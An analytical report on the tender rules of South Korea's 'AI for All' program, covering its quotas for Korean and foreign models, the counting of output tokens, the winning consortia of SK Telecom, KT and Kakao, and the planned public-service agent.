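# Tender Rules for South Korea's Free Citizen AI Chatbot Program

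## What the government asked companies to build, and why

AI for All (모두의 AI) is a South Korean government program under which private companies build and run a free AI service for everyone in the country, with state support planned through 2030. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which owns the program, invited proposals on 13 July 2026. It wanted two main products by the end of the year. One is a general-purpose chatbot, like ChatGPT or Gemini, for everyday questions, searching and writing. The other is a public-service agent, software that finds public services for a user, checks eligibility and helps with the application or files it. Both had to run mostly on Korean AI models. Koh (2026) announced on the government's English website, in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, that neither product would have an extra charge or a usage limit.

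On the day the call opened, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, presented the plan at the National Fiscal Strategy Meeting, which President Lee Jae Myung chaired. *연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수* (정, 2026) reports that Bae told the meeting people should learn AI the way they learn the Korean alphabet and arithmetic. The chatbot was the first stage of his plan. From 2027, every citizen was to have access to an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

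Six bidders applied. On 28 August the ministry chose groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao (안 and 정, *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수*, 2026). The public launch is due on 15 December (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*, 2026).

### A service on top of existing models

The companies did not have to create a foundation model for this program. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that can support many different services. For example, the same model can support a chatbot and an agent that fills in benefit applications.

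Lee Jong-geun, an official in the ministry's AI policy planning division, relied on this distinction at a briefing for bidders on 21 July. Asked whether a September beta and a December launch left enough time, he agreed that the schedule was tight but said that building a service on finished models takes less time than developing a model. He applied the same reasoning to hardware, according to the questions and answers from the briefing published in 안 (2026), *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯"*. The government was offering 512 B200s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors for AI work, and Lee thought that was roughly enough for a chatbot with some public functions. He was referring to development, and said the number of processors for serving the whole country every day could change in 2027.

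Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, each often a word or part of a word. Those a model generates are called output tokens, and the ministry was considering using them to measure how much of the service each model provides.

### Who does what, and under what kind of agreement

The ministry sets the program's aims and main rules, and the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) runs the call on its behalf. The program's official name, according to a caption by 이 (2026) in *모두의 AI 사업 설명회*, is 전 국민 AI 서비스 보편적 활용 지원, roughly "support for the universal use of AI services by the whole people". The word 국민 usually means a country's nationals, but Koh's English notice promises the service to anyone in the country, so the name alone does not establish whether foreign residents are included.

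This division of labour is usual for NIPA's support programs. NIPA's *초거대 AI기반 심리케어 서비스* (2024), the guide to an earlier program for AI in mental-health care, assigns the strategy and basic plan to the ministry. It assigns the call for proposals, agreements, budget, final accounts and evaluation of results to NIPA. In that program, one committee judges the proposals and another reviews the costs, and the companies then do the work and report on it. AI for All followed the same sequence, with a written evaluation, a presentation, a review of project costs, and an agreement planned for early September. The detailed conditions are in a bidding guide (공모 안내서), but this account of them relies on press reports and officials' answers at the briefing, not on the guide itself.

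The winners sign a support agreement (협약), not an ordinary government purchase contract, under which a public body specifies what it wants, pays a price and takes delivery. Under AI for All, the companies offer the chatbot to the public themselves, and the state lends them processors and later helps with their costs. At the briefing, Lee described what the companies are responsible for and what they may decide. They store and manage the user data and are responsible for leaks and errors, although the government intends to watch closely how they use the data. They decide whether the service is an app or a website, and they may sell advertising or paid features around the free core. But they may not just add a few functions to an existing platform, because the ministry wanted a separate AI for All service, which could link to a company's other products.

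None of the questions that 안 printed was about who owns the software. Operation, data, liability and extra revenue all fall to the companies, so presumably they own the software too.

김 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본격 시동···"전 국민 '1인 1에이전트' 시대 만들 것"*, reported a promise of five years of infrastructure support, but this need not bind each year's budget. NIPA set conditions on support in another program, for trials of Korean AI chips. The program's guide, *2025년도 AI반도체 응용실증 지원사업 공모안내서* (2025), required companies to contribute their own money and made the second year's support depend on the first year's evaluation, on policy and on the budget. It is unclear from the briefing whether AI for All also requires companies to contribute money. Lee did say that if a service drew strikingly few users, the government should consider choosing a new company after an annual evaluation.

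The government planned to spend 250 billion won in 2027, including 170 billion won on leasing processors, according to *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year* (Han and Shin, 2026). It meant to withdraw its support gradually once the services had users and income of their own. The ministry will already have lent the processors by the time it learns that a service has failed, so its main leverage over the companies is the next round of support.

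### The reasons the government gave

Foreign companies dominate generative AI in South Korea, and the government worried about what they might do. Koh lists complaints about strict usage limits on free versions and about these companies' power to raise subscription fees or end a service unilaterally. *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다* (정, 2026) reports that the ministry also cited American controls on access to AI as a reason to have Korean models when it presented its work plan to the president on 16 July.

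*AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) reports, alongside the government's plan, that about 23 million people in South Korea use generative AI and only about 2 million of them pay for it, but it cites no survey or date for these figures. If they are about right, some 21 million people rely on free versions whose terms a foreign company can change at will. The figures also weaken the case for the program a little, because those 21 million people already have a free chatbot. The program offers them relief from usage caps and protection against a loss of free access that has mostly not happened yet.

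This kind of insurance is useful only if people would accept the substitute. Lee came close to saying so at the briefing. He put little weight on technical benchmarks and expected the number of users to be the deciding measure, since people would not use a poor service. The ministry's July work plan therefore aimed for a Korean model to rank among the world's top ten in performance by the end of 2026.

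The second reason is unequal use. The ministry wants what it calls an "AI basic society", in which people can use AI whatever their income, age or digital skill. Bae expects AI to raise productivity while destroying some jobs and concentrating wealth, and he presented the program as a way to spread the gains. Mahoning Matters' *South Korea launches free AI agent project for all citizens* (2026), a translated report from the Korean newspaper Asia Today, cites a government survey in which 31.9% of digitally vulnerable people, a group that includes older and low-income residents, had used AI services, against 59.4% of the general public. The article does not name or date the survey, and AI use has been changing so fast that a figure from a year earlier could be well out of date. The percentages also cannot be combined with the 23 million, because that figure counts current users, while the survey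 counts anyone who had ever used an AI service.

A gap of 27.5 percentage points is still large, but a free chatbot may not close it. Free chatbots have existed for years, so cost can hardly be the only reason two thirds of the vulnerable group had never used one. Lack of skill or of an obvious use for a chatbot seems at least as likely a reason. The public-service agent is better suited to that problem because it is meant to tell people, before they ask, about benefits they could claim, and then help them claim them.

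The government also had an industrial motive. Kim and Han describe a hoped-for cycle in which more citizens use Korean models and the models improve as a result. The data rules allow this, since companies may use people's data to improve the service if the users consent or the company first removes identifying information.

The equality aim and the industrial aim both predate the call. According to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the commission that directs national AI policy set out twelve strategic fields at its launch in September 2025, including securing AI models and the AI basic society. AI for All tries to serve both aims with one service, but they can conflict. If the only aim were to help older and poorer users, companies could pick whichever model served those users best, Korean or not. The call instead assigns most of the work to Korean models and allows foreign ones only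 for functions that Korean models cannot easily provide, such as very difficult reasoning.

### The separate competition for Korean models

The program therefore needs Korean foundation models good enough for daily use, and a second state program exists to produce them. This is the independent foundation model project, which Korean newspapers shorten to 독파모. The government gives competing teams processors and other help to develop their own models, and eliminates teams during the competition. While planning the project in 2025, the government called it "World Best LLM" (large language model). AI for All uses the project's criteria for independence. A Korean model that meets them, for instance because its developer trained it from scratch, is a qualifying model.

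박 (2026) noted in *모두의 AI, 통신·AI·클라우드·플랫폼 참전한다…탐색전 치열* that KT and Kakao failed at the presentation stage and never reached the project's main round. Four teams were still competing when the call for AI for All opened in July 2026: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif Technologies. On 18 August the ministry announced that Motif had been eliminated in the second evaluation and the other three remained.

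The margins were small. 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*, reported the average scores of the four teams and the distance between first and fourth place in each part:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of four teams | First to fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

At most 11.4 points out of 100 separated the first-place team from the last. The report does not include the gap between third and fourth place, which decided who was eliminated. A ministry official made a point of praising Motif, whose model had performed almost as well as those of leading foreign companies on difficult coding and agent tests. The three remaining teams were to receive more B200 GPUs.

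Lee had said in July that a model eliminated from the model project could still qualify for AI for All if it met the independence criteria. On the same day, 18 August, the ministry published the list of bidders for AI for All, and all four teams were on it in some role. SK Telecom led a consortium, a group of companies that bids together under one lead company. LG AI Research had joined Kakao's consortium, and Upstage and Motif had joined KT's, according to 서 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*. Those three consortia won ten days later. KT and Kakao now lead two of the three groups that will offer Korean models to the public, although neither company reached the main round of the model competition.

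### The call's main conditions

| Subject | Condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Services | A general-purpose chatbot, a public-service agent and a specialised agent that draws on the bidder's own strengths | 안 |
| Qualifying Korean models | At least 50% | 서 |
| Korean models from other companies | At least 30% | 서 |
| Foreign models | At most 20% | 서 |
| Price and limits | No fee and no usage limit on the essential functions of the chatbot and the public-service agent | 안 |
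| Companies' own revenue | Advertising or paid features allowed for specialised or advanced functions | 안 |
| Winners | Two or three | 안 |
| Selection | Written evaluation, presentation, review of project costs | 안 |
| Processors in 2026 | 512 B200s in total | 서 |
| From 2027 | Budget support for running the free service | 서 |
| Length of infrastructure support | Five years | 김 |
| Deadline for proposals | 11 August, as announced in July | 안 |
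| Planned timetable | Agreement in early September, beta in September, full launch in December | 안 |

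## How much of the service must run on Korean models

Every bid had to draw at least 50% of its service from qualifying models, at least 30% from another company's Korean models, and at most 20% from foreign models. 서 (2026) reported all three figures in *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참* on 18 August, the day the call closed. The same output can count towards both minimums, which is the main reason reports disagree about how much of the service must run on Korean models.

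### Why some reports say 50% and others 80%

Most English reports gave the figure as 50%. The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* gives it in its opening summary, and Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao* lists the two minimums but omits the cap on foreign models. But 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망*, reported that the bidding guide sets a minimum of 80% Korean models. Language only partly explains the difference, since Kim and Han reported the 80% figure in English.

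The 50% and 80% figures are both correct. The 50% figure applies only to qualifying models, which meet the state's criteria for independence. The 80% minimum applies to all Korean models and follows from the 20% cap on foreign models.

The 50% and 30% conditions can overlap, going by an answer that Lee, the ministry official, gave at the briefing on 21 July. Asked whether a company without a model of its own could apply, Lee said the 50% condition does not mention the bidder's own model. Such a company could therefore run 50% or more of its service on another company's qualifying model, and it would then naturally meet the 30% condition too, according to the questions and answers that 안 published. The Next Web seems instead to treat the 80% as the sum of the two, because it has other Korean companies covering "at least 30% more".

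If the same output counts towards both minimums, they shouldn't be added together. Suppose a bidder runs half its service on another company's qualifying Korean model and half on a foreign model. The Korean half meets the 50% minimum and, because it comes from another company, the 30% minimum as well. Only the cap on foreign models rules out the bid.

The two readings can also give different verdicts on the same bid. Take a service with these shares:

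- 30% from the bidder's own qualifying model
- 30% from another company's qualifying model
- 25% from a smaller model of the bidder's own that does not qualify
- 15% from a foreign model

On Lee's account, a bid with 60% of the service on qualifying models, including 30% on another company's models, would pass. If the 30% had to come on top of the 50%, the bid would fail, because the other company's share would count only toward the 30% requirement, leaving just 30% to meet the 50% requirement.

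The three figures add up to 100, so whoever drafted them may have pictured a service that gets 50% of its output from a main model, 30% from other Korean companies and 20% from abroad. Lee's answer does not require that split.

### What makes a Korean model independent

At the briefing, Lee gave training from scratch as an example of the independence criteria but did not name the others.

A developer that trains a model from scratch starts with random weights, the model's internal numbers, and sets all of them through its own training. It is cheaper to download a model whose weights another company has published and train it further, for instance on Korean text. A model made this way does not meet this criterion, even if it writes excellent Korean and the company that did the extra training is Korean.

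Many models fall between these two cases. A company might train the language part itself and add an image-reading component trained by a foreign company. It might train from scratch but copy a published foreign design, or train on text generated by a foreign model. The phrase "from scratch" does not settle any of these cases, and Lee did not address them. A bidder with such a model takes a risk, because a ruling against the model would remove its whole share from the 50% test.

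It is also unclear who makes that ruling. In Korean, Lee's sentence can mean that a model counts if the company judges that it meets the criteria, or if someone else judges that it does. He said that such a model could be "recognised", which suggests that the company makes the claim and the ministry or NIPA accepts or rejects it, but he described no procedure.

A model eliminated from the state competition can still qualify. The competition ranks teams against each other, so at least one must lose even if they all trained their models from scratch, but any number of models can meet the independence condition. Motif lost in August because evaluators rated it lower on usability, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. Usability is unrelated to how a company trained its model. A model need not have entered the competition, as 서 also reported, so Kakao's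 own model, Kanana, could in principle qualify.

Bidders had a fairly wide choice of models. The four teams still competing in July were publishing their latest models as open source, so anyone could download and run them, and the government thought this supply sufficient. 이 (2026), in *[현장] 흥행 여부가 성적표…한국형 챗GPT, 이용자 수로 평가한다*, reported this from the briefing. A bidder could also pay to use another company's model over the internet, or negotiate the rights to it.

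The examples below assume that a Korean company's model can count towards the 80% and the 30% without qualifying, which is the more natural reading of "Korean". In the same answer, Lee said that a model meeting the criteria could be recognised as a Korean model. Read literally, that would make independence the test of being Korean, and a Seoul company's reworked version of a foreign model would not count towards the 80%. That reading would make the 50% minimum pointless, because at least 80% of the service would already have to come from qualifying models.

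### Counting by output token

On 21 July the ministry had not yet decided what unit the percentages would be based on. Lee said it was considering output tokens, and 이 described this as the likely choice. The August reports on the close of the call repeat the percentages without a unit. It is unclear whether the ministry later formally adopted output tokens.

The ministry planned to check compliance in two stages. During selection, evaluators would judge whether the bidder's tiering and routing were sound. Tiering means sorting models into levels, typically small, cheap ones for easy requests and large ones for hard ones. Routing means using software to send each request to one of those models. Once the service was running, officials would check the actual shares from its logs.

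At the selection stage, then, the share is only a forecast. The company controls the routing but has no control over what people ask. If they ask more hard questions than it expected, and it sends those to a foreign model, the foreign share rises. The company could program its router to stop using the foreign model as the share approached 20%, but then a hard question might get a worse answer at the end of the month than at the beginning. (That assumes a monthly count. The ministry could also count by the day or the year, and the reports do not settle whether the chatbot and the public-service agent count together or separately.)

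The later check depends on the companies' own records. NIPA would need either direct access to the logs or a way to test whether they are complete.

Output tokens are still a sensible unit because they are easy to count and reflect the cost of running a model better than the number of requests does. But they can distort the measured shares, since models split text into tokens differently and may use different numbers of tokens for the same Korean sentence. Suppose Korean models write 84% of the text in a service and a foreign model writes 16%, but the foreign model needs one and a half times as many tokens for the same text. The token ratio is then 84 to 24, which puts the foreign share at 22%, over the cap. Designing a Korean model to write Korean in fewer tokens would likewise lower its measured share.

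Many current models also write long reasoning before they answer, and the user often sees little or none of it. If the ministry counts this text, a model that writes long reasoning will have a much larger share than its visible answers suggest. Agents raise the same problem because they generate a lot of text while filling in a form or calling another program. Officials have not addressed hidden text in their published answers.

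### Four example mixes

The table applies the three tests to 100 output tokens. "Own" means the bidder's own model and "other" means another company's.

| Mix | Qualifying | From another Korean company | Foreign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own qualifying 60, other Korean 30, foreign 10 | 60 or more | 30 | 10 | Passes |
| Own qualifying 75, other Korean 20, foreign 5 | 75 or more | 20 | 5 | Fails the 30% test |
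| Other qualifying 85, foreign 15 | 85 | 85 | 15 | Passes |
| Own qualifying 40, other non-qualifying Korean 45, foreign 15 | 40 | 45 | 15 | Fails the 50% test |

The stated purpose of the 30% test is to diversify the Korean AI industry, so it stops a large company from keeping all the work for its own model. It has little to do with reducing dependence on foreign companies, and it promotes diversity imperfectly. The bidder that runs 85% of its service on a single outside Korean model passes, although it supports only one model developer, while the bidder that runs 95% of its service on Korean models fails because it divides that share 75 to 20 between two companies.

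For the mix with 40% from the bidder's own model, the independence criteria determine whether the bid passes. If the other company's model met them, the share of qualifying models would rise from 40% to 85% and the bid would pass without any change to the service.

The reports leave open whether a partner in the bidder's own consortium counts as another company, but the winners' plans suggest that it does. Kakao intends to combine Kanana with K-EXAONE, a model from its partner LG AI Research, according to 김동원 (2026), in *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*. If partners did not count, Kakao would have to find another 30% outside its consortium, even though LG AI Research is one of the country's leading model developers.

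Counting requests instead of tokens could change whether a service meets the 20% cap on foreign models. Suppose that out of 100 requests, Korean models answer 85 everyday questions with 200 tokens each, and a foreign model answers 15 hard ones with 2,000 tokens each. The foreign share is 15% by requests, which passes, but 64% by tokens (30,000 of 47,000), which fails. With answers ten times as long, a foreign model could take only about 2.4% of requests before it reached the cap by tokens. These lengths are invented, but hard problems do tend to need long answers.

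Counting tokens can also understate reliance on a foreign model. If a foreign model handles 30 out of 100 requests by looking at a photograph and returning a 20-token description, and Korean models answer the other 70 with 200 tokens each, the foreign share is 30% by requests but about 4% by tokens. A company could thus depend on a foreign model for nearly all image tasks and stay far below the cap. Generated pictures and speech are even harder to include, because a count of text tokens does not measure them.

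### When a foreign model may do the work

Gong Jin-ho, who heads the ministry's AI policy planning division, told the briefing that the intention was for companies to use Korean models first and foreign ones only as far as necessary, as 이 reported. He said many people misread the 20% as permission to use foreign models for up to a fifth of the service. Besides very difficult reasoning, acceptable uses of foreign models include multimodal work, which involves images, sound or video as well as text, according to 안.

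So a company with a foreign share of 15% could still break the rule if it used the foreign model for ordinary conversation. An official can calculate the share by adding up tokens from a log, but checking whether a Korean model could have done the same job is much harder, because someone would have to give it the same requests and compare the answers. The result would also change over time, since a function that no Korean model handles well in September may be routine for one by the following summer.

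Bids with a higher share of Korean models also score more points, 박 reported, so a bidder that planned for exactly 80% was eligible but at a disadvantage against one that planned for 95%. These points presumably fall under contribution to the Korean AI ecosystem, which carries 20 of the 100 points in the presentation round. It is unclear whether a winner has to keep the share it promised or only the 80% minimum. If only the minimum binds, bidders had an incentive to promise more than they expected to deliver. Heavy use of foreign models can also count against a company in evaluation, but the published answers list no fine or other fixed penalty.

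The state also does not pay for the use of foreign models, according to 장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] "해외 정부와 다르다*. This exclusion may not cost a company much in 2026, when the support consists of processors. It should cost more from 2027, when the government plans to help pay for running the services. The essential functions have to be free and unlimited, so a company that sends a request to a foreign model pays for the answer itself and can recover the money only from advertising or paid extras. I expect this expense to limit foreign use more reliably than the cap, because it applies from the first token and does not depend on an audit.

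The reported cap covers foreign models whether a company pays for access over the internet or downloads published weights and runs the model in Korea. The government was worried that a foreign supplier could raise its prices or cut the country off. Only paid access carries that risk, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer decides. Including downloaded models in the cap makes more sense as support for Korean developers than as protection against a loss of access.

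### What the quota may cost in quality

A company that must use Korean models for most of its service cannot always use the best model available. Kim Dong-hwan, head of the Korean AI company 42Maru, raised this problem on the day the ministry announced the winners. He told 김동원 that the services would have to compete directly with foreign models by December. He thought the Korean models were not yet good enough, based on the benchmarks and user tests in the state competition.

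The published scores from the competition give him some support, but they do not measure the gap. No team scored above 30 of the 40 benchmark points. Of the 40, 25 came from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that also tests foreign models, and 15 from tests by the National Information Society Agency, a Korean public body. The points are converted scores, and 안 gives no foreign model's result on the same scale, so the teams' average of 22.5 does not mean 56% of the performance of ChatGPT or Gemini. Some people suspected teams of tuning their models to the known tests. Artificial Analysis investigated at the ministry's request and found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

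The models also seem respectable by international standards. Epoch AI, an American research group, selected models from all four teams as notable, according to a headline of 11 August listed with 한 (2026), in *[독파모 2차 발표] '국가대표 AI' 3파전 돌입…정예팀에 B200 3천장 푼다*. This does not necessarily mean they are as good as the best foreign models.

When the government began recruiting teams in June 2025, its own target was higher, at least 95% of the performance of the latest global models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Launches 'National AI Team' Recruitment*. The day after the August results, 유선희 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?···독파모가 드러낸 한계* that the ministry was reconsidering the competition's format, on the view that picking a winner among Korean companies would not be enough to compete globally.

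On 1 December Bae, the science minister, told a cabinet meeting that AI for All had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign AI. 송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*, reports no test behind the figure and no foreign product used for comparison. The public could not check it because only people connected with the services were using the beta at the time. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show that Korean models alone have reached 90%, because the rules allow up to a fifth of the service to come from foreign models. It also measures something different from the 95% target, so the two figures should not be compared directly.

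In response to the quality objection, Bae said there would be no point in offering the equivalent of a free foreign chatbot, and that the advantage lay in getting something close to a paid one for free. He also asked for time, since he expects the service to be complete only at the end of 2027. Meanwhile, to support the models themselves, the government plans to give each of the three teams left in the competition about 1,000 B200s, nearly twice as many as all the AI for All companies share. The ministry values six months of this support at about 40 billion won per team.

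The ministry also hopes that Korean models will improve through use, but that depends on who gets the data. The company that runs the service holds the records of what users asked and where the answers failed. If it relies on another company's model, as the 30% rule encourages, that model's developer can learn from those records only if the two companies agree to share them. 장 raised a similar concern, that the program would do less for Korean models if experience from the services did not reach the models' developers.

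In July, Lee Seung-hyun of Liner, a Korean AI company that later joined SK Telecom's consortium, defended the limited use of foreign models. He argued that Korean companies lacked experience running their models at large scale, even where the models performed adequately, and that some help from foreign models would protect quality in the early months while the companies gained that experience.

The quota for Korean models works best if foreign models can take the hardest requests, which the rules allow. It probably also does little harm to answers to simple questions, since a good Korean model can already answer most of them satisfactorily. Quality is likely to suffer most on moderately hard requests, such as summarising a long contract, which a Korean model can do passably but a foreign one would do better. These requests do not clearly meet the condition for using a foreign model, which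 is that Korean models cannot do the work. If the ministry counts output tokens, the hardest questions may use up most of the 20% allowed for foreign models anyway.

The 30% rule can lower quality even when no foreign model is involved. SK Telecom plans to build its service around its own model, A.X K2. If that is the best Korean model for the job, the company must still use models from other Korean developers for at least 30% of the output.

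## The required services: a chatbot, a public-service agent and a specialised service

Each bid had to combine a chatbot with a public-service agent and a specialised agent that builds on the bidder's existing strengths, as 안 explained after the July briefing. The public-service agent has the longest list of tasks, which includes alerting people to benefits they could claim and filing their applications.

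Reports differ on how much of an application the public-service agent will handle. 안 and 김 (2026), in *정부, K-AI로 전 국민 무료 챗봇 만든다…연내 출시*, both describe software that applies on the user's behalf, while the English report in Mahoning Matters says only that it will assist with applications. An assistant can simply complete a form for the user to submit, but an agent that files the form needs authority to act for the user and a connection to the receiving office. 안 describes filing as a goal, so an agent that could not yet file in December would not necessarily break the rules.

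The winners chose different specialities. *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation Emerge as Final Winners of "AI for Everyone"* (Han, 2026) lists health and finance for SK Telecom, care for older people and tax for Kakao, and education and property for KT. Much of this depends on the companies' partners. KT, for example, is connecting its service to the price-comparison site Danawa, the fashion shop Musinsa and the property site Zigbang. In November, 이 reported in the Financial News a worry in the industry that the services would work only with companies inside each consortium, because shopping and finance sites around the world have been turning AI agents away.

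### What was due in December and what could wait

| Function | As announced in July | As planned in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Public-service agent | December 2026 | Scope at launch unclear, with benefit guidance to be added in 2027 |
| Specialised agents | Required in the bid, but reports disagree on whether they were due in December | From 2027 |
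| Bookings and payments | From 2027 | Train tickets from 2027 |

In July, 안 wrote that the winners had to launch both the chatbot and the public-service agent in December. 장 also listed the specialised service for December. However, 최 and 윤 (2026) report in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* that by 26 November the companies planned to concentrate on the chatbot in 2026 and connect specialised agents from 2027, partly because of growing concern about the side effects of AI agents. NIPA's additions for 2027 include agents for booking KTX high-speed trains and for guidance on public benefits.

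The public-service agent's first task was supposed to be guidance on benefits. If that guidance arrives in 2027, the December version may do little more than issue certificates, or it may offer some basic guidance that NIPA plans to improve. 최 and 윤 do not say which. The retreat was at least partly foreseeable, since 김 reported from the July briefing that the upgrade to AI agents would come in 2027.

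The government wants to go beyond public services from 2027, with personal agents that help people manage their assets, study and plan for retirement, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026).

### Why the ministry wanted both

Bae, the science minister, argued on 20 July that people would leave the foreign services they already use only for something better. His first priority was therefore to add public-service agents with functions that foreign platforms lack, The Express Tribune reported. At a meeting on 4 September, he told the winning companies that the program would fail unless it clearly differed from foreign AI, according to Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon* (2026).

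The argument holds for only part of what the agent does. A foreign chatbot can already explain the conditions of a Korean grant, because they are on public websites, but it can't look up the user's official records or submit an application to a Korean office. A service like Britain's GOV.UK Chat, which 장 describes as answering questions about welfare, pensions and housing from official information, would not differ from foreign chatbots in the way Bae wants. For that, the agent needs the functions that depend on government systems, which are the ones most likely to be missing in December.

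The agent probably benefits more from being paired with the chatbot than the chatbot does. Most people apply for a benefit only occasionally, so an agent that did nothing else would struggle to keep regular users. 이 reported a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59 in which 68.5% wanted to use AI for All for searching and answers, and 38.6% wanted guidance on government support and help applying for it. But the survey left out everyone over 59, and older people, who are among those the program most wants to reach, could well have answered differently.

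Bae also warned the companies that people would be disappointed if the new services differed little from what Korean telecom and platform companies already offered. This second test may be harder to pass. Kakao, for example, already offers public services inside its messaging app, KakaoTalk.

### The Interior Ministry's assistant

The Ministry of the Interior and Safety runs most of the systems the agent would need. Government24 (정부24) is the state's website for official documents and applications. 국민비서, which English reports call the National Secretary or Citizen Secretary, is the ministry's digital assistant. A third service, 혜택알리미, alerts people to benefits.

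In March 2026 Kakao and the Interior Ministry launched a pilot of an AI version of 국민비서. When a user requests a document in a KakaoTalk channel, such as a resident registration certificate, the software explains who is eligible, takes the user through identity verification and issues the document. Kakao (2026) said the pilot covered more than 100 types of certificate and could search for and book over 1,200 public facilities, such as sports centres. Kakao left proactive recommendations, like the alerts planned for AI for All, for a later stage. By June the pilot accepted voice commands and let users submit and verify certificates, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Unveils 'AI National Secretary'... Issue Electronic Certificates via KakaoTalk* (2026).

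Kim and Han reported in July that the AI for All agent would work with 국민비서 to issue certificates, book facilities, recommend scholarships and handle welfare applications. The pilot shows that issuing certificates and booking facilities are technically possible, but not that all three consortia have the same connections or that any of them can file a welfare claim.

The Interior Ministry also has its own plans. In June it announced an agent, due around the end of 2026, that would issue official documents in response to a spoken request (최, 2026, *대화만으로 민원 해결하는 'AI 에이전트' 도입*). In August it told the cabinet that it would connect Government24, 국민비서 and the benefit alerts, and offer personalised help through a single AI assistant from 2027 (박, 2026, *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*). That assistant could give AI for All the connections it lacks, but the two could also compete, since both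 would tell people what they are entitled to. The two ministries' plans are compatible if the Interior Ministry builds the connections once and lets the three consortia use them, but its August plan, as 박 describes it, does not mention AI for All.

### One application, step by step

In this invented example, a 24-year-old woman on a low income rents a room and applies for a local government rent grant. Applicants must be under 30, have a lease in their own name and earn less than a set amount. The table shows how the agent described in the July plan would handle her application.

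| Step | What has to happen | Government system needed? | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agent finds the grant and tells her about it | Yes, unless she enters her details herself | Planned |
| Identification | She proves who she is | Yes, to accept the proof | Works in the 국민비서 pilot; SK Telecom is developing its own link |
| Consent | She lets the agent use certain records for this purpose | Yes, to check what she has allowed | No common government standard as of mid-November |
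| Records | The agent obtains proof of her address and income | Yes | The pilot issues certificates; wider access is under discussion |
| Eligibility | The agent compares her records with the conditions | Yes, for current rules and the final decision | Planned |
| Application | The agent submits the form | Yes | Planned, with no confirmed link for grants |
| Confirmation | The office returns a receipt and later a decision | Yes | No confirmed link |

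SK Telecom has given the most detail about its connections. 최 and 윤 reported that it is developing a way to issue 83 kinds of certificate through Government24, with identity checks through PASS, the mobile carriers' verification app. Certificates could help the woman with much of the process. If she can obtain proof of her address in the chat, the agent can read it and she can attach it to the application. But a certificate shows her situation on one day and only covers facts for which an office issues a document. The agent would need regular access to her records to detect that she became eligible after losing her job, or she would have to tell it.

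If the agent wrongly tells the woman that she is eligible, she wastes some time and the office rejects her application. It is worse if the agent wrongly tells her that she is ineligible, for example because it counts her parents' income when the grant depends only on hers. She doesn't apply, the office never hears from her, and the company's logs show a conversation that ended normally. Reviewing rejected applications won't reveal this kind of mistake, so someone would have to take a sample of the people the agent turned away and check their cases by hand.

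A missing connection is easier to notice. If the agent cannot reach the local government's system, it can list the documents she needs and send her to the right website, but a foreign chatbot can do that too. SK Telecom partly solves this with an agent that telephones shops and government offices that have no official API, a standard way for other software to connect. A call may be enough to find out which documents the office wants, but an official seems unlikely to accept an application by phone from software with no proof that the woman had authorised it.

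The agent could also file an application that she didn't want. She might ask whether she could get the grant, and the agent might treat her question as an instruction. Or accepting the grant might make her ineligible for a larger one. The obvious protection is to show her the finished form and wait for her approval before sending it. That makes the service a little less automatic, but it probably takes her less than a minute.

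### Does a service inside KakaoTalk count as separate?

Lee, the ministry official, explained at the briefing that each company must run a separate AI for All service and may not just add a few functions to an existing platform. Kakao's plan comes close to breaking this rule, because it wants people to search, apply for public services, book and pay within KakaoTalk conversations. 박 (2026), in *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'…모두의 AI 개발 시동*, reported that Kakao chose the app, which has 49 million users, so that nobody would need to install anything. People can also reach the service through a phone service from Kakao's partner LG Uplus, according to 김 (2026), in *[현장] '모두의 AI' 연내 출시 속도…3개 컨소시엄 핵심 전략은*.

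This can satisfy the rule as Lee stated it, because he required a separate service but left its form to the company. A service can run inside KakaoTalk and still have its own name, terms of use and user count. Kakao has applied for trademarks on two possible names, 닥터톡톡 and 톡톡박사, but had not chosen either by late November. The ministry selected Kakao after seeing its proposal and a video of its prototype, so evaluators presumably accepted the basic design.

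The case against Kakao is that its users can already get certificates and book sports centres in KakaoTalk through the 국민비서 pilot. If the new service looks like the old channel with a chatbot attached, it will be hard to distinguish from the added functions that Lee ruled out. Counting users would also be a problem, because the published rules do not define a user. A KakaoTalk user who taps the AI button by accident should not count the same as someone who asks AI for All questions every day.

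KT's plan to put its AI into the Daum portal, internet television and its partners' sites raises a similar question. KT's position is easier to defend because it also plans an app and a website.

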